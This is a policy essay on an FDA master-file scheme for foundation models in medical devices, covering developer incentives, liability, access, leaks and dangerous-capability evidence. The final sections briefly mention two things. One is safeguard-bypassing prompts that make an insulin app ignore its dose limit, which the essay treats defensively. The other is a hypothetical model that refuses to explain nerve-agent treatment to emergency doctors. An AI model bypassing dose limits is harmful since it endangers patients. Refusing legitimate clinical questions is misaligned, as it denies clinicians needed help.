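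An alert need not reveal the developer's secrets. In the valsartan case, companies could begin recalling products once they knew the supplier and the impurity, without the full recipe. Regulators also had to tell patients not to stop taking their tablets on their own, because stopping suddenly was more dangerous than the NDMA. An alert about the model behind an insulin app might need similar advice, since some patients could be worse off if the app stopped working. The regulator could tell deployers to turn off dose recommendations, keep the emergency instructions running, and return to an earlier version of the model if tests showed that version did not have the fault.

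## Whether model developers would file, and on what terms

The FDA has conceded that model developers may have little incentive to file. Innolitics notes that Question 25 of the August 2026 discussion paper asks what would make a voluntary file useful. An ingredient maker files because it would otherwise lose its customers. A general-purpose model developer may have few such customers to lose, and a file could expose it to lawsuits, leaks and demands from competitors.

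### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies, among others. The total is weak evidence of support for the file, because the FDA let commenters skip questions. It is not clear how many commenters support the file or whether any model developer has committed to submitting one. Still, several of the main groups have taken positions on AI devices that suggest what kind of file they would accept.

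The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both model providers and device makers, asked the FDA to develop its testing standards with industry and standards bodies and to set objective criteria for rating a device's risk. It warned that without such criteria, companies might describe similar devices differently and reviewers would have no common standard. The same could happen with model files if each developer decided for itself what counted as a known failure.

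In comments to the FDA on an earlier AI document, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) said its members include several leading developers of foundation models, including large language models (CTA, 2025). In a separate letter on generative AI, CTA asked for flexible guidance and warned against overly restrictive requirements. It wanted the agency to check first whether existing oversight covered devices using generative AI, but thought existing approaches would probably need meaningful changes. A voluntary file under an existing program seems compatible with this position, and a compulsory one much less so.

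Device makers have generally resisted new rules. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the FDA's advisers met in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency already had sufficient powers over generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways. The same split appeared in an earlier round of more than 100 comments on monitoring AI devices after sale. According to MedTech Dive, device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing frameworks, medical groups wanted manufacturers to handle the reporting, and patients wanted stronger reporting. The American Medical Association has since called for risk-based oversight (AMA).

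Some patient advocates are more worried about products that a master file would not cover. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. A Foundation Model MAF helps the FDA only when a deployer applies to sell a device, so it would not help when patients ask a general chatbot about their insulin.

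A voluntary file seems unlikely to meet much organized opposition, because groups that want more oversight could see it as a start and groups that want less would not have to take part. But it could still fail if developers don't use it.

### Why ingredient makers file

A drug maker's application has to account for how its supplier makes the active ingredient. The supplier can give the drug maker the details, send them to the FDA in a master file, or lose the sale. A company that mainly sells active ingredients to drug makers would lose most of its revenue without these customers, so it has little choice, even though the file is legally voluntary.

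A supplier is under pressure to file when the regulator insists on the information and the customers who need it make up a large share of the supplier's business. Neither condition clearly holds for foundation models.

The FDA sometimes asks about a model's training, as it did with Llama 2, but UpDoc got clearance before the Foundation Model MAF existed. As long as deployers can pass review without a file, developers will lose few sales by refusing to submit one.

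The market for these devices is also small. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was generative. The department apparently does not count UpDoc's product. Many companies avoid FDA review by building administrative tools or products that follow established guidelines. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," said Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman. Dexcom added generative AI wellness advice to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said this required no submission to the FDA.

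The FDA's paper may not change this quickly. Covington points out that the paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as medical devices. Deployers may therefore stay out of the regulated market until the rules are clearer, and developers may wait for those deployers before preparing files.

### Whether medical customers could matter enough

A developer might decide whether to file by comparing the cost of a file with the extra profit it would bring. Using invented figures, suppose a file costs $1 million to prepare and $500,000 a year to maintain, an average of $750,000 a year over four years. If each medical deployer brings the developer $100,000 a year in profit, the file pays for itself once it wins or keeps eight deployers that would otherwise have chosen another model. Deployers that would have stayed anyway do not count, so a developer could have a hundred medical customers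 and still gain nothing by filing.

The FDA could make developers more likely to file by consistently asking deployers for information that only the developer has. A deployer choosing between two similar models would then have a good reason to pick the one with a file. The first to file might be a smaller developer trying to win medical customers from a larger one. If it succeeded, its competitors would have to consider filing too.

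But this pressure could also hurt deployers. If the FDA demanded the information before any good developer had filed, deployers might abandon their products or build only unregulated ones. Faster review would be a safer incentive for developers to file. If the FDA reviewed model updates in advance, as it does with new processes in its sterilization pilots, customers could adopt the developer's newest models sooner.

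General-purpose technology companies prepare detailed evidence for regulated customers when the market is large enough. US federal agencies generally require cloud services to be authorized under FedRAMP, a government security program, so cloud companies prepare long security packages that many agencies can reuse. But the federal government is a very large customer that makes its own purchasing rules. Medical deployers are separate companies, many of them small, and the FDA does not buy on their behalf.

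Other regulated industries could add to the demand for these files. A bank and a hospital might both want evidence about a model's security, training data and change control. If their regulators accepted the same core file, the developer could spread the file's cost over more customers, though each regulator would still need evidence specific to its own field.

A developer's own medical ambitions might matter more. OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and McCarty (2026) suggested in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use could bring the company under FDA regulation. If a developer had to prepare evidence for its own device, letting other deployers cite part of it would take little extra work. But those deployers might then be competitors, which the developer might prefer not to help.

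Another attraction, according to Hall Render, is that developers could take a more direct part in device regulation without becoming the sponsor of any device. This is valuable only if courts would also treat the developer as a supplier. If filing makes it easier for injured patients to sue, the developer's lawyers may advise it to forbid any use of its model in medical devices.

### Liability and the loss of implant materials

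Suppliers of implant materials made a similar decision in the 1990s. Vitek, a Texas company, had sold jaw implants containing Teflon that it bought from DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant.

DuPont won nearly all of these cases, and in 1996 a federal appeals court upheld rulings in its favor. But DuPont spent far more on its defense than it had earned from the sales. In the early 1990s it told implant makers that it would stop supplying its materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers also restricted their sales, and makers of heart valves, artificial blood vessels and other devices had to look for substitutes.

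Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. In it, Congress found that implants were an extremely small part of the market for these materials. It also found that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable, but that the cost of lawsuits was one reason suppliers had left.

Under the Act, a patient can generally recover from a supplier only if the supplier also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not match the contract or the specifications. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss it from a lawsuit early, before it has to hand over most of the documents usually required. After a judgment against the manufacturer, the court can bring the supplier back in if there is evidence that the supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing caused the harm. Congress excluded the silicone in silicone gel breast implants, which were the subject of thousands of lawsuits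 at the time.

Under the Act, the specifications a supplier must meet include those in a master file that it submitted to the FDA and currently maintains for device approval, a detail that is especially relevant to AI. The file therefore helps define what the supplier is responsible for, giving the supplier a strong defense if its material matches the file and the patient a claim if it doesn't.

The Act covers implants, so it would not protect the developer of the model behind an insulin app. Congress could pass a similar law for models, and part of the argument for the Act would apply to them too. Medical devices may be a small part of a developer's business, and one large set of lawsuits could cost the developer more than it earns from all its medical customers.

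Model developers also have a weaker case for legal protection than suppliers of raw materials do. A developer's training largely determines how a model answers a question about insulin, whereas a company that makes Teflon does not decide how a jaw implant works. If the model gives a dangerous answer despite reasonable instructions from the deployer, the developer may have been the only company able to prevent it. A law that protected developers as fully as suppliers of raw plastic could remove a good reason to fix such faults.

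A narrower rule could protect the developer from claims about the deployer's choices, such as removing a safety check or offering an adult product to children. The developer would remain liable if it filed something false, left out a relevant failure it knew about, or supplied a model that did not match the file. The protection should apply only to statements specific enough for a court to check, such as an error rate on a named test for a named version. A developer should not gain a defense by filing "the model may make mistakes," because that describes almost every possible fault.

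Outdated files need a separate rule, because a statement can be accurate in March and wrong by June. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, but a developer that forgets to update its file may not have lied. The scheme could give developers a few days to report a newly discovered dangerous failure. It should treat a developer that promptly corrects an honest mistake more leniently than one that hides it. Otherwise, developers would have a reason not to investigate odd test results, which might show that the file was wrong.

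The implant case also shows that legal protection is a limited incentive. Long after the Act passed, DuPont still warned customers not to use its materials in implants without a written contract covering that use. The Act had reduced the legal risk but had not made implants a larger part of DuPont's business.

### Control over who can cite the file

A developer that files gains some control over which companies can use the file, and a case from generic drugs is a warning about that control. In December 1998, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued the drug maker Mylan over its deals for the ingredients of the anxiety drugs lorazepam and clorazepate.

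According to the FTC's complaint, Mylan had arranged exclusive 10-year licenses to the drug master files of Profarmaco, an Italian company that made both ingredients. In return, Mylan would share its profits on the drugs with Profarmaco, its parent company Cambrex, and their US distributor. Other drug makers could not use Profarmaco's ingredients in the United States without permission to cite its files, and they would need FDA approval to switch to another supplier.

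Mylan then raised its prices. The FTC said a bottle of 500 clorazepate tablets went from $11.36 to about $377, and a bottle of 500 lorazepam tablets from $7.30 to about $190. Mylan denied breaking the law but agreed in 2000 to pay $100 million to settle with the FTC and the states. The settlement also restricted similar deals.

A large device maker could try the same strategy with a foundation model by paying the developer not to sign letters for other insulin apps. Competitors might still be able to rent the model, but FDA reviewers could not use the file to evaluate their apps. The case against Mylan suggests that the FTC could challenge such an agreement if it harmed competition.

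The law is less helpful if a developer acts alone. US companies are generally free to choose their customers, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), and courts rarely order a company to deal with a competitor. If a developer with its own insulin app refused to sign a letter for a competing app, the competitor might have no legal remedy. The scheme would therefore need its own rule against unfair refusals.

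A rule could require any developer that wants the program's benefits to sign a letter for every customer that meets published conditions. The developer could refuse a customer that had not paid, had broken its usage rules, or planned a use the developer had good reason to consider unsafe. It would have to explain a refusal in writing within a set time, perhaps 30 days, and could not sell exclusive rights to the file. The FDA might need new powers to order developers to comply, but it could more easily make the rule a condition of a faster review.

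Even then, a developer could get around the rule by refusing to supply the model or by charging a competitor much more for it. The FDA has little experience policing software prices. A deployer that competes with its own model supplier would still be safer if its product could run on a second model.

A developer should not be able to withdraw its authorization once the deployer has submitted its application, unless the developer discovers that the evidence is wrong. The FDA's ban on withdrawing authorization for a device file takes effect only after approval. Under the same rule, a developer could sign a letter of authorization in January, launch a competing product in April and withdraw the letter in May, while the deployer's application was still under review.

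A letter is also of little use if the developer switches off the model, and an emergency such as a security breach could force it to do so without notice. Hall Render advises device companies to arrange incident response and contingency plans with their model suppliers. Under such a plan, the insulin app might keep its emergency instructions working on the patient's phone when the model is unavailable.

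### Paying for evidence

US pesticide law takes much of this control away from the company that produced the evidence. To sell a pesticide, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and supply data on its effects on health and the environment. If each new seller had to repeat the same studies, the cost would keep many companies out and the public would learn little from the repeats.

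The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, as Congress amended it in 1978, therefore lets a later applicant rely on an earlier company's data in exchange for payment. It works as follows:

1. The company that registers a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its supporting data for 10 years. During that time, others need its permission to cite the data.
2. For 15 years after a company submits data, later applicants must offer to pay for using it. Once any exclusive period is over, the company cannot refuse.
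3. If the two companies can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can ask for binding arbitration.
4. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. A later applicant that refuses loses its registration.

The chemical company Monsanto challenged this system in court. It said it had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. It argued that the EPA was taking its property by using the data to evaluate competitors' products and by disclosing some of it to the public.

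In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property protected by the Constitution. But whether the government had taken that property depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What it could expect | The Court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | The law gave no guarantee of confidentiality or exclusive use | No taking |
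| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The law promised to protect data it had marked as trade secrets | Use or disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto did not get enough compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit data in return for registration | No taking, as long as the EPA followed the law |

The FDA should therefore settle the terms of a model file before it accepts one. If it promises that only its device reviewers will read the file, then later sends the file to other agencies or lets deployers cite it without the developer's permission, the developer might have a claim for compensation. The claim is much weaker if the agency states these possibilities at the start, though some developers may then decide not to file.

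The government's freedom to set terms also depends on what the company gets in return. Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. Under the court's lead opinion, permission to keep selling a lawful product was not enough in return. A law that forced developers to file secrets and let the government publish them might face a similar challenge, and it would be harder to defend than one that kept the files confidential.

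The pesticide system would work differently for AI. Two companies can sell the same chemical, so a study of one company's product is usually relevant to the other's. Two developers' models differ, so a developer could not prove much about its own model by citing a competitor's file. Compulsory access would instead benefit deployers using the same model, who already pay the developer for it, while a pesticide company's competitors would otherwise pay it nothing.

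The fee for a letter authorizing a deployer to rely on a developer's file could be fairly low. The developer could recover the file's cost through its ordinary prices or charge each deployer a share. If a file costs $1 million and 20 deployers divide it equally, each pays $50,000. With only four deployers, each pays $250,000, which a startup might not have. Basing each share on revenue would help small companies, and later deployers could reimburse earlier ones for part of what they paid.

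Pesticide law gives arbitrators no formula for what a company should pay to rely on another's studies, so the companies can argue over whether to base the payment on a share of the studies' cost or on the value of entering the market sooner. A published fee schedule for model files would avoid many of these disputes. The developer should not be able to charge a competing deployer the full value of the deployer's product, because that would amount to refusing the letter of authorization.

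The FDA would also need money to review the files. It could charge developers a fee timed like its fee for generic drug ingredients, so that they would not have to pay until they had a customer.

### Leaks

A collection of model files would be an attractive target for thieves. One file might contain the architecture of a leading model, the sources of its training data and a list of its weaknesses. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but prosecuting them would not undo the disclosure.

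The best protection is for the FDA to collect only what reviewers need. A file on the model behind an insulin app need not include the weights or the training code. Reviewers could get by with the types and origins of the training data, along with the developer's checks for overlap with medical tests. The developer could let reviewers read the most sensitive records on its own secure system and give the FDA only a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, which would reveal any later alteration, but it would have to keep the originals available.

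Developers may worry as much about lawsuits as about theft. Copyright owners who sue a developer want to know what it used for training, and a master file might contain a summary. Refusing to file would not fully protect the developer, because a court can order it to produce its own records. But a file would give lawyers another document to request, and the developer could not easily explain any difference between the file and its own records. The scheme should require an agency to notify the developer before releasing any part of a file to a court or anyone else, so that the developer has time to object.

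The agency should also log everyone who opens a file and promptly tell the developer about any suspected leak. If the leaked information helps attackers get past a model's safeguards, deployers need to know too. A notice to them could name the safeguard to replace or monitor without explaining how to defeat it.

### Evidence about dangerous capabilities

Some evidence about a model could hurt people far outside medicine, such as a finding that the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Device reviewers rarely need the details, and most would not be qualified to judge them.

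The medical file should contain only the safety information that affects the device. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and a deployer uses the model in an app for emergency doctors. Reviewers need to know that the app might refuse to explain how to treat a patient exposed to a nerve agent, but not how the model could help someone produce one. The developer could describe the refusals in the medical file and send the dangerous test results to an agency with the expertise and security to handle them.

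Methods for getting around a model's safeguards are harder to separate, because they may also work against the medical product. If a type of prompt makes the insulin app ignore its dose limit, reviewers need to know about it. The developer could describe the general type of attack and how often it succeeds, while keeping the working prompts on its own system for authorized testers. The deployer would need enough information to add a defense, such as a fixed limit outside the model.

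The scheme should also settle what happens when an FDA reviewer finds evidence of a severe danger. Strict confidentiality could prevent the reviewer from warning the right people, but too many exceptions could deter developers from filing. A reasonable compromise would name the agencies that may receive such evidence, set a high threshold for sharing it, and require the FDA to tell the developer unless doing so would increase the danger. After *Monsanto*, the FDA would be wise to put this exception in the terms before the first developer files.
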